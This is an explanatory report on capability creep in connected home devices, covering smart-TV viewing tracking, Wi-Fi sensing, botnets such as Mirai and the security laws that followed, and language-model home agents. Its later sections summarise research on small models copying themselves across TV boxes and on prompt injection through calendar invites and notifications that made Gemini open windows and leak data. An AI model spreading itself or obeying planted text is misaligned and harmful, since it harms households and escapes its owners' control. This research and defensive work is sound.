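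A larger study, *Watching the Watchers*, covered 12 televisions and eight operating systems in 5,943 automated experiments. Those operating systems together run about 95% of American smart TVs. Its findings on opting out were less reassuring. Most of the televisions stopped contacting the suspected ACR servers after the opt-out, but models from Samsung, Roku and Vizio did not stop completely, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026), which summarises reports by The Verge. Opting out made no difference to this traffic on the Vizio set. Vizio said the traffic was routine diagnostics, not ACR data, and the researchers could not check because it was encrypted.

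O'Keeffe (2026), in *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch*, reported a better result for a different Samsung model, whose regular bursts of data stopped after the tester withdrew consent. However, the published chart shows traffic to an address with "log-ingestion" in its name, and Anselmi and colleagues thought that a similarly named Samsung address carried logs rather than fingerprints. Opting out has some effect on most televisions, but viewers cannot be sure that it stops all tracking.

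Finding the setting is also difficult. O'Keeffe found it under six names, including "Interactive Service" and "Enhanced Viewing Service". On one Hisense set it was part of a picture mode, and its description covered how it improved the image but was unclear about where the data might go. On Vizio's set, buyers who refused to share data got no apps, and they had to do a full reset if they later changed their minds. Amazon told The Verge that ACR was off by default on its televisions. In July O'Keeffe had found two data-collection settings turned on by default on Amazon's Fire TV, so either the default has changed since or Amazon does not count those settings as ACR.

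Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL in December 2025, claiming that they recorded what people watched without consent and sold the information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). A court temporarily barred Hisense from collecting the data, but a judge refused such an order against LG and Texas dropped that case after eight days, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025). In January another judge granted an order against Samsung, withdrew it and then denied the state's request, all within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas' Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026).

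Samsung nevertheless settled in February 2026 and agreed to get Texans' express consent before collecting viewing data, though it maintained that it had never broken the law. The agreement adds disclosures and consent screens but does not ban the software, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*. LG no longer faced a case but accepted similar terms in May, according to National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026). The other three cases were still open then. Samsung and LG are updating their televisions to make the changes.

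### Wi-Fi routers as motion detectors

A Wi-Fi signal reaches a laptop by several paths. Some of it travels straight from the router, and some bounces off walls, furniture and people. The copies add up or partly cancel, depending on how far each has travelled. The receiver constantly measures the combined effect at many nearby frequencies so that it can decode the data. Engineers call this measurement channel state information.

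When someone walks through the room, the reflected paths change length and the measurement fluctuates. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is about 6 centimetres, so even a 3-centimetre change in one path can turn a copy that strengthened the signal into one that weakens it. Motion-detection software records how much the measurement varies in an empty room and reports movement when it varies more.

Routers measured their wireless signals for years before companies sold those measurements as a way of sensing people. In 2019 Linksys offered motion detection as a subscription for some of its existing home routers. Comcast, one of the largest American internet providers, introduced a similar feature called WiFi Motion for its newer routers in 2025. The customer turns it on and chooses up to three devices that stay in one place, such as a printer or a television, and the router monitors the signal between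 itself and those devices for disturbances. Comcast's terms let it disclose the resulting information in a law-enforcement investigation without further notice to the customer.

Motion sensing through a router is useful for people who want a simple alarm or want to know that an elderly parent is up and about, and it is less intrusive than a camera. The provider can also use it to see when a home is empty. Visitors are even less likely to notice it than a doorbell camera, because routers have no lens and are already in most homes.

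In 2025 Todt, Morsbach and Strufe of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology went beyond detecting motion and tested whether ordinary Wi-Fi signals could identify people. They used beamforming feedback, a short report that a device sends so that the router can aim its signal. The report is unencrypted, so anyone nearby with suitable equipment can receive it. The system identified people almost perfectly among 197 volunteers, but it was trained on earlier recordings of the same volunteers walking through a controlled space. Identifying people would be much harder in a home with pets and several people moving at once. The result is good evidence that the signal contains enough information to identify someone, but only weak evidence that any router in use today could do it.

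### Camera glasses

The current line of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses went on sale in October 2023 with a camera for photos and videos and a voice assistant that could not interpret images. Within months Meta was testing an update that let the assistant answer questions about the camera's view, and in April 2024 it made the feature generally available in the United States and Canada. The glasses could now use the same camera to translate a menu or describe a room, which helps blind people.

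In October 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that outsiders could add face recognition to Meta's smart glasses without the company's help. They streamed video from a pair to Instagram, and a computer program picked out faces in the stream and sent them to PimEyes, a public face search engine. A language model then inferred a likely name from the web pages PimEyes found, and the students looked up the person's address in other databases. They did not release the program. Meta noted that a phone app could have done the same, but people tend to notice when someone points a phone at them.

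The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its glasses, under the internal name "Name Tag". According to the newspaper, an internal document from 2025 suggested launching when the groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns. Companies drop many such plans, but if the document is genuine, somebody at Meta considered timing the launch to avoid public scrutiny.

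### What slowed each change

Of these restraints, only biometric law kept an ability out of a product before launch, and it did so without a regulator examining a doorbell. Amazon's lawyers could read the Illinois act and estimate the cost of violating it. The act applies to any product that collects face geometry, whether it could do so when sold or gained the ability years later, so nobody has to decide whether an updated doorbell is a new product. The drawback is that people in Illinois who want a doorbell that recognises their children cannot get one from Ring, even if every visitor would agree.

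The same act may have influenced Meta. In 2021, months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois case, Facebook shut down the face recognition that tagged people in photos and deleted more than a billion face templates. The company cited growing public concern and unclear rules, so the settlement was probably not the only reason. In 2024 Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion over the same feature. The reported plans for the glasses suggest that such payments can delay a feature without permanently preventing it.

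Enforcement against television makers came much later in the technology's life. The FTC acted against Vizio about three years after the company began collecting viewing data, and Texas sued Samsung 13 years after Samsung adopted ACR. Neither action removed ACR. That may be the right result, since O'Keeffe makes a fair case that viewing data helps to pay for cheap televisions and that some buyers would accept the bargain if they understood it. But buyers' protection then depends heavily on the consent screen, and O'Keeffe found that refusing consent meant losing the apps, even though Vizio was already under an order about consent.

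The public reacted fastest. Four days after the Super Bowl advert, Ring and Flock Safety, a company that runs licence-plate cameras for police, cancelled a planned partnership that would have let police request video from Ring owners. Ring said the project would have needed more time and resources than expected. It kept Search Party and Familiar Faces, the features people had actually complained about. The reaction also depended on Amazon advertising what its cameras could do in one of the world's most expensive slots, so a company that adds an ability quietly faces little risk of a similar reaction.

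So far none of the three has done much to slow Wi-Fi sensing. Customers have to turn it on, it has caused no major scandal, and the Illinois act lists eyes, fingerprints, voices, hands and faces but not the way a body disturbs a radio signal. The act doesn't list clothing either, so it might not cover a camera that recognised people only by their clothes.

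## What the security history of connected devices shows

In most of the cases so far, the company that sold the product also decided what to add to it. An internet connection can let strangers do the same. Shops and homeowners had security cameras and video recorders for decades before manufacturers put the recorders online so owners could check the driveway from a phone. That is a small change to the connection entry on a capability profile. But a recorder that can send video to its owner can send any data to any internet address, and anyone who can log in can decide what it sends and where.

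The usual product checks in 2016 did not cover password security. Electrical tests dealt with shocks and fires, and radio tests dealt with interference. A camera could pass both even if every unit of the model had the same password, which anybody could look up.

### How Mirai spread

On 1 August 2016, a program called Mirai started searching the internet for devices like these. It built a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices controlled together. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traces the botnet's growth until the end of February 2017.

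Mirai relied on passwords that many devices shared. Makers often set the same username and password on every unit of a model, and many owners never changed them. Mirai came with a list of 62 such pairs and tried ten of them, chosen at random, on each device it found. If a device's pair was on the list, one visit had about a 16% chance of success (10 divided by 62). A growing botnet makes many visits, and after 13 visits to the same device, the chance that at least one had worked was about 90%. If each device had come with its own random eight-character password, ten guesses would almost certainly have failed, because there are about 218 trillion possibilities.

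Within the first minute of Mirai's spread, 834 devices were searching for others to infect. Mirai had infected about 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The botnet then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, peaked briefly at 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by late February.

These numbers are careful estimates. The researchers watched a block of 4.7 million internet addresses set up only to receive traffic. They could pick out Mirai's search messages by a quirk that would occur by chance only about once in four billion messages. These messages came from 55.4 million addresses, but internet providers often give a home a new address, so counting addresses would have greatly exaggerated the botnet's size. The researchers instead counted how many devices were searching at the start of each hour.

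Most of the devices had little capacity, searching for other devices to infect at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, or a few lines of text, although their true capacity was probably somewhat higher. Restarting a device removed Mirai but did not change the password, so Mirai could infect the device again.

Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type or maker of the device in less than a third of the records they collected. Among those, security cameras, video recorders and home routers were the most common. Some came from obscure brands, but the well-known companies Huawei, Cisco and ZTE were also among the makers with the most infected devices.

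### What went offline

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, the operator of a botnet orders every device in it to send traffic to one target until the target can no longer respond to real visitors. In September 2016, Mirai's operators directed more than 600 gigabits per second at Krebs on Security, the journalist Brian Krebs's website, in one of the largest attacks then on record. They also attacked OVH, a French hosting company.

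The best-known attack, on 21 October, was against Dyn. Dyn ran part of the internet's directory, which turns website names into the numerical addresses browsers need. While Dyn was overwhelmed, many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites, even though those sites' own computers were working. The attack brought the internet "to a near standstill" for many users on the American East Coast, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

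A different group probably carried out the attack on Dyn. Mirai's author had published its source code three weeks earlier, and other people had started running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, and the cluster used against Dyn was separate from the one used against Krebs and OVH. Together, the operators launched more than 15,000 attacks in about five months, many against game servers and some against Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telecoms company.

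In late November a new version spread through a flaw in the remote-management feature of some home routers and caused an outage for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

Most of these attacks harmed people other than the devices' owners. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices on the day of the largest attack on Krebs. A shopkeeper in Bogotá whose camera was being used to attack an American website would still have seen a normal picture of the shop. The shopkeeper would have had no reason to complain, so the maker would have had no reason to fear losing a customer, and an authority that depends on reports from the public would have received none.

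Much of the repair came through updates and network operators. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the outage, which probably explains why the botnet shrank from its peak. Between September and February, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by more than 38,000, or 98.5%. The researchers suspected that some operators had acted against Mirai, since owners were unlikely to have fixed so many devices themselves. Mirai is good evidence for the makers' argument about updates, because a company that could not change its routers after sale would have had to replace them or leave them open to attack.

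### Kimwolf and the off-brand television box

Botnets have since become larger. Kimwolf, which emerged in 2025, infected over two million devices, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is more than three times Mirai's peak, though the comparison is rough because size estimates depend so much on the method. Most of the infected devices were off-brand Android TV boxes, small computers that stream video to a television.

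Many boxes of this kind accept commands from other machines on the same network without a password, which is worse than having a password that everyone knows. They also lack some of the protection that helped against Mirai. The brand on the box may belong to a reseller that has no engineers and no way to send out a fix. A capability profile might have to list the factory, perhaps a reseller, and anyone else who gains access as able to change such a product.

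The number of hijacked devices is also a poor guide to harm. Stanciuc mentions that a network linked to the Chinese state took control of 1,500 routers and other devices earlier in 2026. A group that wants to hide its activity or watch particular targets may need only a few devices in the right places, and has good reason to avoid the attention that two million devices would attract.

### The rules that followed Mirai

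California acted first, with a law on connected devices that its governor signed in September 2018, almost two years after the attack on Dyn. The law took effect on 1 January 2020 and requires manufacturers to give each device "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to the device from outside the home network, the manufacturer can meet this requirement by giving each unit its own password or by making the owner set up a new login before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

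The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published EN 303 645, a security standard for connected consumer devices, in June 2020. Its security provisions fall under 13 headings. The first bans default passwords that are the same on every unit, the second calls for makers to provide a way to report security flaws, and the third concerns keeping software up to date. Others include encrypted communication and deleting personal data. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding.

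Since 29 April 2024, the United Kingdom has required makers of connected consumer products to avoid shared default passwords, publish a contact for reports of security flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Makers declare their own compliance, and fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The rules set no minimum length for the update period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one. But they do require makers to disclose the period, which FTC staff could not find for most of the American products they checked. In the European Union, security requirements for internet-connected radio equipment became mandatory on 1 August 2025, and the Cyber Resilience Act will extend similar requirements to nearly all digital products.

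The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices. The Federal Communications Commission approved it in March 2024, and the White House announced its launch in January 2025. To use the label, a maker must have an accredited laboratory test the product against criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which include access control, data protection and secure software updates. The programme then stalled. The Commission investigated UL Solutions, which it had chosen to lead the programme, over the company's ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the label.

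| Rule | Date | Time since the attack on Dyn | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | In force January 2020 | 3 years 2 months | Yes |
| EN 303 645 | Published June 2020 | 3 years 8 months | Not by itself |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Approved March 2024 | 7 years 5 months | No |
| UK regime | In force April 2024 | 7 years 6 months | Yes |

Three weeks after Mirai's code was published, other people used it to attack Dyn. Lawmakers took between three and eight years to ban the shared passwords that Mirai exploited, although the fix was cheap and few experts disputed it. Some of that delay is reasonable, since the British government published a voluntary code of practice in 2018 and manufacturers need time to change their production. But a ban on shared passwords was about as easy as a rule for connected devices could be. Rules about what a device may infer would be more contentious,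 so they would probably take longer.

The rules also do little about products already in homes. If a camera from 2016 lacks a unique password, a law that took effect in 2020 does not change that. The maker has to send an update, or the owner has to replace the camera.

It is difficult to say how much the rules have helped. Kimwolf's growth after the California and UK laws took effect is weak evidence that they failed, because the botnet consisted mostly of off-brand boxes. That pattern would fit laws that improved established companies' products and missed everyone else's, but it would also fit if off-brand boxes were simply numerous and easy to hijack. A fair test would compare infections among similar products sold before and after each law.

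### What these rules do not ask

Security rules deal with who can get into a device. They mostly don't cover what the device can infer or do when only the maker and the owner control it. A doorbell with a unique password, a published contact for security reports and a stated update period meets all three British requirements, and it still meets them if the maker adds face recognition through an update.

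Two of the rules partly address capabilities. California's law requires security features to suit the device's function and the information it may collect, so a doorbell that starts to store face templates may need better protection than one that only detects motion. The law does not cover whether the doorbell should store them. EN 303 645 requires makers to document a device's external sensors, such as microphones and cameras, clearly for users. If the standard had existed in 2017 and Google had followed it, buyers of Nest Secure would have known about the microphone from the start. But the standard does not require makers to list what the software infers from a sensor, which is the part of the profile that changes most often after sale.

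This narrow scope is defensible, because narrow rules are easier to follow and enforce, and a regulator that had to judge every new feature might never have set rules for passwords. But buyers may read a security label as a judgement on the whole product. A speaker that only its maker can change may be very secure, but the maker can still add any feature it likes.

### Spare computing power

A television box needs a processor fast enough to decode high-definition video, and that processor is mostly idle while the television is off. The box is sold for watching films, but whoever controls its software can use it as a general-purpose computer. Spare computing power is a capability, like an unused microphone, because later software can put it to new uses without new hardware.

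Spare computing power is often useful to a device's owner. Some Echo models had enough to process voice commands at home, an option that kept recordings away from Amazon's servers. Spare capacity for future software may also keep a product useful for longer. But an intruder can use the same capacity, and language models have made it more valuable.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which tested whether small language models could run on cheap household devices and spread between them. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers learned in training) and run them without the developer's involvement.

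For one experiment they bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total. They used a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, so no single box could hold the model. The memory needed just to store a model is roughly

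memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 26 billion parameters takes up 52 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common format. Even at 4 bits it takes up 13 gigabytes, more than three times what one box has. The researchers used fewer bits per parameter and split the model into pieces, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). Each box then did part of the calculation.

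The model worked, but at less than half a token per second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 200-word answer would take at least nine minutes. That is too slow for a voice assistant, but speed matters much less for a program that runs unnoticed at night.

Stanciuc reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip made by Nvidia. With two million devices, the ratio is

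2,000,000 devices / 40 chips = 50,000 devices per chip

At $55 each, 50,000 television boxes would cost $2.75 million, while a single H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody who had to buy the boxes would build a computer this way, but a botnet's operator pays for neither the boxes nor the electricity.

Forty chips is also a small number by the AI industry's standards, enough to fill only five standard servers. If all two million devices in the network were boxes like those in the test, they would form about 133,000 groups of 15. Each group would produce less than half a token per second, so together they would produce fewer than 67,000 tokens per second. That would be enough to write a great many fraudulent messages, but not to train a leading model or run one for many users. The estimate compares only computing power, and boxes in different homes would also have to exchange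 data over ordinary internet connections.

### The warning about models that copy themselves

Zhou and Freeman were mainly concerned with a program that would carry a language model with it, use the model to work out how to run on each new device, and spread from there. Such a program would have no central point that anyone could switch off. Mirai also copied itself, but could infect only the kinds of device its creators had prepared for. In the Anthropic tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers warned that small models may be only months away from spreading by themselves across household devices.

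The small models, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes combining them and did not manage the whole process. For the full test, Anthropic set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed the program on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to finish the task, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Anthropic extrapolated from the small models' past rate of improvement to forecast that they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

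One result suggests the gap could narrow without better models. According to Nolan, when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Mistakes that stop one copy may therefore matter less to later ones.

The tests also left out much of the difficulty. Anthropic removed some security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the target machines required no login, that the researchers' own software started the programs and that the programs had explicit instructions to spread. He wrote on X that the researchers had set the test up to work and still had not shown what they claimed in their title, as Nolan reported.

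Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading across real household devices. The objection about logins is weaker, because Mirai got into hundreds of thousands of devices with 62 pairs of usernames and passwords, and many cheap television boxes require no password. A test without a login is therefore less artificial for these products than for a bank's computers. The explicit instructions matter if the worry is that a model might start to spread on its own, but much less if the worry is that a criminal will give it those instructions.

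Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat of self-replicating AI less novel than it seems, and the history of botnets supports this. Ten years ago, a self-copying program without a language model reached 64,500 devices in less than a day. A language model would let such a program adapt to unfamiliar devices, but would also make it considerably slower and easier to detect.

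A program has to double about 21 times to grow from one device to two million. Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, and at that pace 21 doublings would take just over 26 hours. Anthropic expects a program built on small models to double every few days. At three days per doubling, the same growth would take nine weeks even if nobody tried to stop it, which would give defenders much more time to notice.

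Self-replicating AI would also be easier to notice than Mirai, which was a small file, because even a compressed language model takes up several gigabytes. According to Stanciuc, internet providers could detect large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate, and could quarantine the affected customers. An expert made a similar point about company networks in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, which covered an earlier experiment. The expert was referring to models of hundreds of gigabytes, so the argument is weaker for small ones. People also rarely monitor home networks, so most of the detection would be left to the provider.

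According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommended making devices harder to infect but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay". The fall in infections on Telefónica Colombia's network suggests that a provider can do a great deal once it decides to act. But disconnecting a television box does not repair it. If its maker has disappeared or never sends updates, the owner can either keep it offline, where it is useless for streaming, or throw it away.

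## Language-model agents in household products

Makers of older voice assistants decided in advance which requests a speaker would act on. Makers of language-model agents decide which devices and services the agent can use, and the model determines what to do with them. Amazon made this change with Alexa+, and Google is making it by replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home. A change to a model the owner has never heard of can therefore give a lamp or doorbell new abilities.

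### From a spoken request to an action

An older assistant turns speech into text and matches the text to one of a fixed set of commands, which engineers call intents. "Turn on the kitchen light" matches an intent for switching something on, and "kitchen light" fills the intent's blank for the device. The assistant then runs code that a programmer wrote for that intent. If someone says "I can't see what I'm chopping", no intent matches and nothing happens. The fixed set of commands limits the assistant, but it also lets anyone at the company list what the assistant does.

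An agent deals with the same sentence in steps:

1. The speaker sends the recording to a server, where software usually turns it into text.
2. The software gives the language model this text, some general instructions, a list of the devices in the home and a list of functions. A function is a command that a device or service accepts, such as setting the brightness of a light in a given room.
3. The model picks a function and writes out a call to it, for example "set brightness, kitchen, 100%".
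4. Ordinary software checks that the call is valid and sends the command to the light.
5. The software gives the result to the model, which either calls another function or tells the person that the light is on.

The model only produces text, and the software around it determines which tool calls take effect. Running the model in a loop lets an agent look things up before it acts. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) gives the example of a house with a robot vacuum on each floor, where finding the right vacuum is harder than stopping it.

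An agent can also combine functions in ways that no programmer planned. If it has 20 functions, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences of three calls. Adding one more function raises the number to 9,261, because the new function can combine with all the old ones. Most of these sequences would be pointless, but nobody has tested more than a few of them.

### What one new connection changes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for an agent to find out what functions a service offers and call them. The service runs a program called an MCP server, which Google's *MCP Reference* describes as a proxy between the model and the outside service. Without a standard, developers may have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service, or up to 500 for 10 agents and 50 services. MCP reduces this to one per agent and one per service,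 or 60 in total.

On 16 September 2026 Google announced Home MCP, which gives outside agents access to homes that run on its Google Home system. According to Li (2026), in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*, Google named Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and its own Antigravity. Any other agent that supports the protocol can also connect. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reported that a connected agent can reach every device in the home, including doorbells, thermostats and light bulbs, and the history of what those devices recorded.

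Suppose a family that bought a Nest doorbell in 2023 now connects Claude to it through Home MCP. The doorbell's camera and software are unchanged, but a parent can now ask what the children did when they got home and receive a summary with clips. Google's early testers built this, as well as summaries of footage from several cameras and weekly counts of laundry loads. Even the laundry counts can be sensitive, because a record of when appliances and lights were on shows when people are at home, much as a smart electricity meter does.

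The doorbell's capability profile has changed in inference, connection and control over updates. If Anthropic releases a better model, the doorbell's footage becomes more informative without Google or the family doing anything.

The owner has to set up Home MCP deliberately, by creating a project on Google's cloud service, setting up a login screen and copying credentials into the agent. Google warns that the result may be "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". According to Bonk (2026), in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*, access is limited to American subscribers who pay $20 a month, and they were to receive it over the following weeks. Google also blocks agents from unlocking doors. The setup may become easier, because Google already suggests asking the agent to do it. Only the owner chooses to connect the agent, though it may also affect the children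 in the example or a visitor on the doorstep.

Other companies are adding agents to their apps. SwitchBot, which makes motorised curtains, smart locks and household robots, launched an assistant called Kata in August 2026. Owners need only a recent version of the app to use it, according to Rao (2026) in *SwitchBot's smart home devices are getting a major boost*. Kata can control several devices with one command, create automations (standing rules such as closing the curtains at sunset) and identify a new product from a photo of its box. SwitchBot limits users to 100 requests a day. Two months earlier, the smart-home company Homey released an update that connected its system to ChatGPT, according to Wilmot (2026) in *Homey's latest update lets ChatGPT build your smart home for you*.

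A new model can also make familiar devices behave worse. Diaz (2026) reports in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* that Google released a large update for Gemini for Home in October after the assistant had been struggling. The lights and thermostats in owners' homes were presumably working properly. Zhou's (2026) review of research on home assistants, *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, lists unexpected changes in behaviour after a model update among the problems that still lack mature solutions. Zhou recommends tracking model versions and repeating the same tests after each change. Software companies do this routinely, but a device maker that uses a supplier's model may not know when the model has changed.

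### How well agents run a home

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six language models on requests from HomeBench, a collection of 175,000 smart-home tasks. They used its hardest category, in which one request covers several devices and includes some instructions that the home cannot carry out, such as dimming a light that does not exist. They scored each answer with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

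Here P is the share of the agent's commands that were correct, and R is the share of the needed commands that the agent gave. If a request needs four commands and the agent gives five, three of them correct, P is 60%, R is 75% and F1 is about 67%.

On 250 requests, the four stronger models scored between 77% and 90%, depending on the setup, and two older open models scored between 28% and 52%. Letting the models act, observe the result and try again made little difference to most of them and lowered the scores of some. On a further 25 cases in which something had gone wrong, such as a power failure, a cloud outage or a bad update, every model scored between 33% and 49%.

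The second test is small, and another language model wrote its cases, though the researchers checked them. The researchers also chose cheap models, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better on both tests. The gap between the two sets of scores is still a reason for caution, because an owner who sees an agent handle the lights correctly for months learns little about what it will do when the heating fails in winter.

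In a live home system with a mix of real and simulated devices, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave the agent a temporary access token that the owner could revoke. They also withheld every function that touched the operating system or the network. When they asked for restricted information, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had and failed. The software around the model prevented access, which is reassuring because a maker can check that software far more thoroughly than a model.

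Agents have benefits, especially for people whom connected homes have served badly. Home Assistant, the popular open-source system used in these tests, is hard to install and maintain, and Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez think agents could help ordinary users find faults and read error logs. Someone with poor sight or limited use of their hands can say what they want in their own words instead of navigating menus or remembering exact phrases. People with memory problems may benefit even more.

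Zhou describes DESAMO, a prototype for older people that uses a microphone to listen for falls and cries for help as well as ordinary commands. This kind of inference from sound would worry a visitor, but it might save the life of someone who lives alone. However, most of the evidence comes from prototypes and simulated homes. Zhou warns against treating such a device as a replacement for professional care, and does not claim that companion assistants relieve loneliness, because the long-term studies that could show it are missing.

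### Models that run on the device

A small enough language model can run on a home hub or on the device itself. Requests then do not have to go through a cloud service, and the lights still respond when the internet connection fails. Processing voice commands locally could also restore some of the privacy that Echo owners lost when Amazon stopped offering it.

*On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, one of the studies in Zhou's review, used a single model both to interpret commands and to write replies. The model remained accurate with each parameter stored in 8 bits, but at 4 bits it became noticeably worse at choosing the right device service. On noisy requests and requests outside its training, accuracy was about 80% to 86%, and an answer took five or six seconds on average.

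*Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same work more favorably. It gives the model's size as half a billion parameters, which would take up about 500 megabytes at 8 bits each, and says the model matches the usefulness of cloud systems with total privacy. The delay and error rate make the claim about usefulness hard to accept, at least for conversation, but the model is a credible alternative for single commands.

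Much smaller models are now available. In its August 2026 roundup, the technology publisher O'Reilly listed Needle 2, a model Cactus Compute designed to call tools and operate devices. It needs only 28 megabytes of memory, which can hold at most 56 million parameters at 4 bits each, so O'Reilly's figure of 45 billion must be a misprint. A model this small could run on the cheap chips in many household devices, and a maker might therefore be able to turn a product already on sale into a simple agent with one update.

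A home assistant described as "local" may still send data outside the house. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) presents HomeLLaMA, an assistant that runs on a device in the home, and Zhou notes that it pairs its small model with a larger one in the cloud. This design can give better answers with less exposure, provided the owner knows when a request goes out. Zhou suggests that the system record each outside call, the reason for it, and the data sent.

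Zhou also argues that local models are not inherently safer, since they can have the wrong settings or too many permissions like any other software. Local models also make capability creep harder to track. A researcher who monitors a home's network traffic can see that a speaker is sending audio to a server, but a model that listens and draws conclusions locally may produce no traffic at all. Flaws are also harder to fix, because a company can repair a cloud model for everyone at once, but a model inside a device stays flawed until the device is updated, and an off-brand product may never get an update.

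### When planted text operates the home

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them. This works because the model receives the owner's request, the maker's instructions and fetched material, such as a calendar entry, in a single stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but nothing guarantees that it will.

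Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Google's Gemini assistants by planting instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents that they sent to their own accounts. When the user asked an everyday question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant fetched the planted text along with the real entries. In some scenarios it then opened the windows of an apartment, turned on the boiler or controlled the lights. In others it started a video stream of the user, revealed roughly where they were or leaked the subject lines of their emails.

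The attacker needed only the victim's email address. The assistant already had permission to operate the windows, so the attacker didn't have to guess a password or break into a device. The rules that followed Mirai would not have prevented this, because a motor with a unique password and the latest software would still have opened the window.

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios using a method they adapted from a car-industry security standard. They rated an attack's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where higher means easier for the attacker. Under their criteria, an attack averages 2.5, or "very likely", if it needs an ordinary laptop (3), a competent programmer (2), less than a day of preparation (3), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2) and a common action by the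 user (2). They rated ten of the scenarios high, very high or critical, including all three that involved household devices. The paper gives this share as 73%, though ten out of 14 is 71%.

The researchers estimated that a combination of defences would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. The defences include keeping the assistant's component agents from sharing context and asking the user to confirm an action that follows from outside material. The estimate is fragile because the six scores with the defences in place average about 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely". If one score were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and the worst attacks would again be high risks on the researchers' scale. The researchers also did not test the combination, so the new scores are judgements about what attackers would need.

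Google learned of the findings in February 2025 and deployed fixes before publication. These required more confirmations before sensitive actions, handled web links more strictly and used classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to detect planted instructions. The only victims were the researchers themselves, and Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement, but the researchers had shown it the attacks on video.

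Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a layered approach, in which a defence at one stage may catch what another missed. This makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. Jungco's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (June 2026) reported that researchers at the security company SafeBreach had found a way to influence Gemini through notifications on Android phones. Gemini could read notifications aloud and reply to them, so a crafted message from WhatsApp, Slack or several other apps could change what it said, trigger connected tools or plant false information in its long-term memory. Google fixed the problem by improving classifiers on its servers, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

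The two studies point to a kind of capability creep that is easy to overlook. When an assistant can open windows, each new source of text it reads, such as notifications, gives strangers another possible way to open them. A review that judged each connection separately would probably approve both, since reading notifications alone changes nothing in the home. Home MCP raises the same concern because an owner might connect an agent that also reads email and browses the web. The block on unlocking doors is valuable here because it applies whatever the agent has read.

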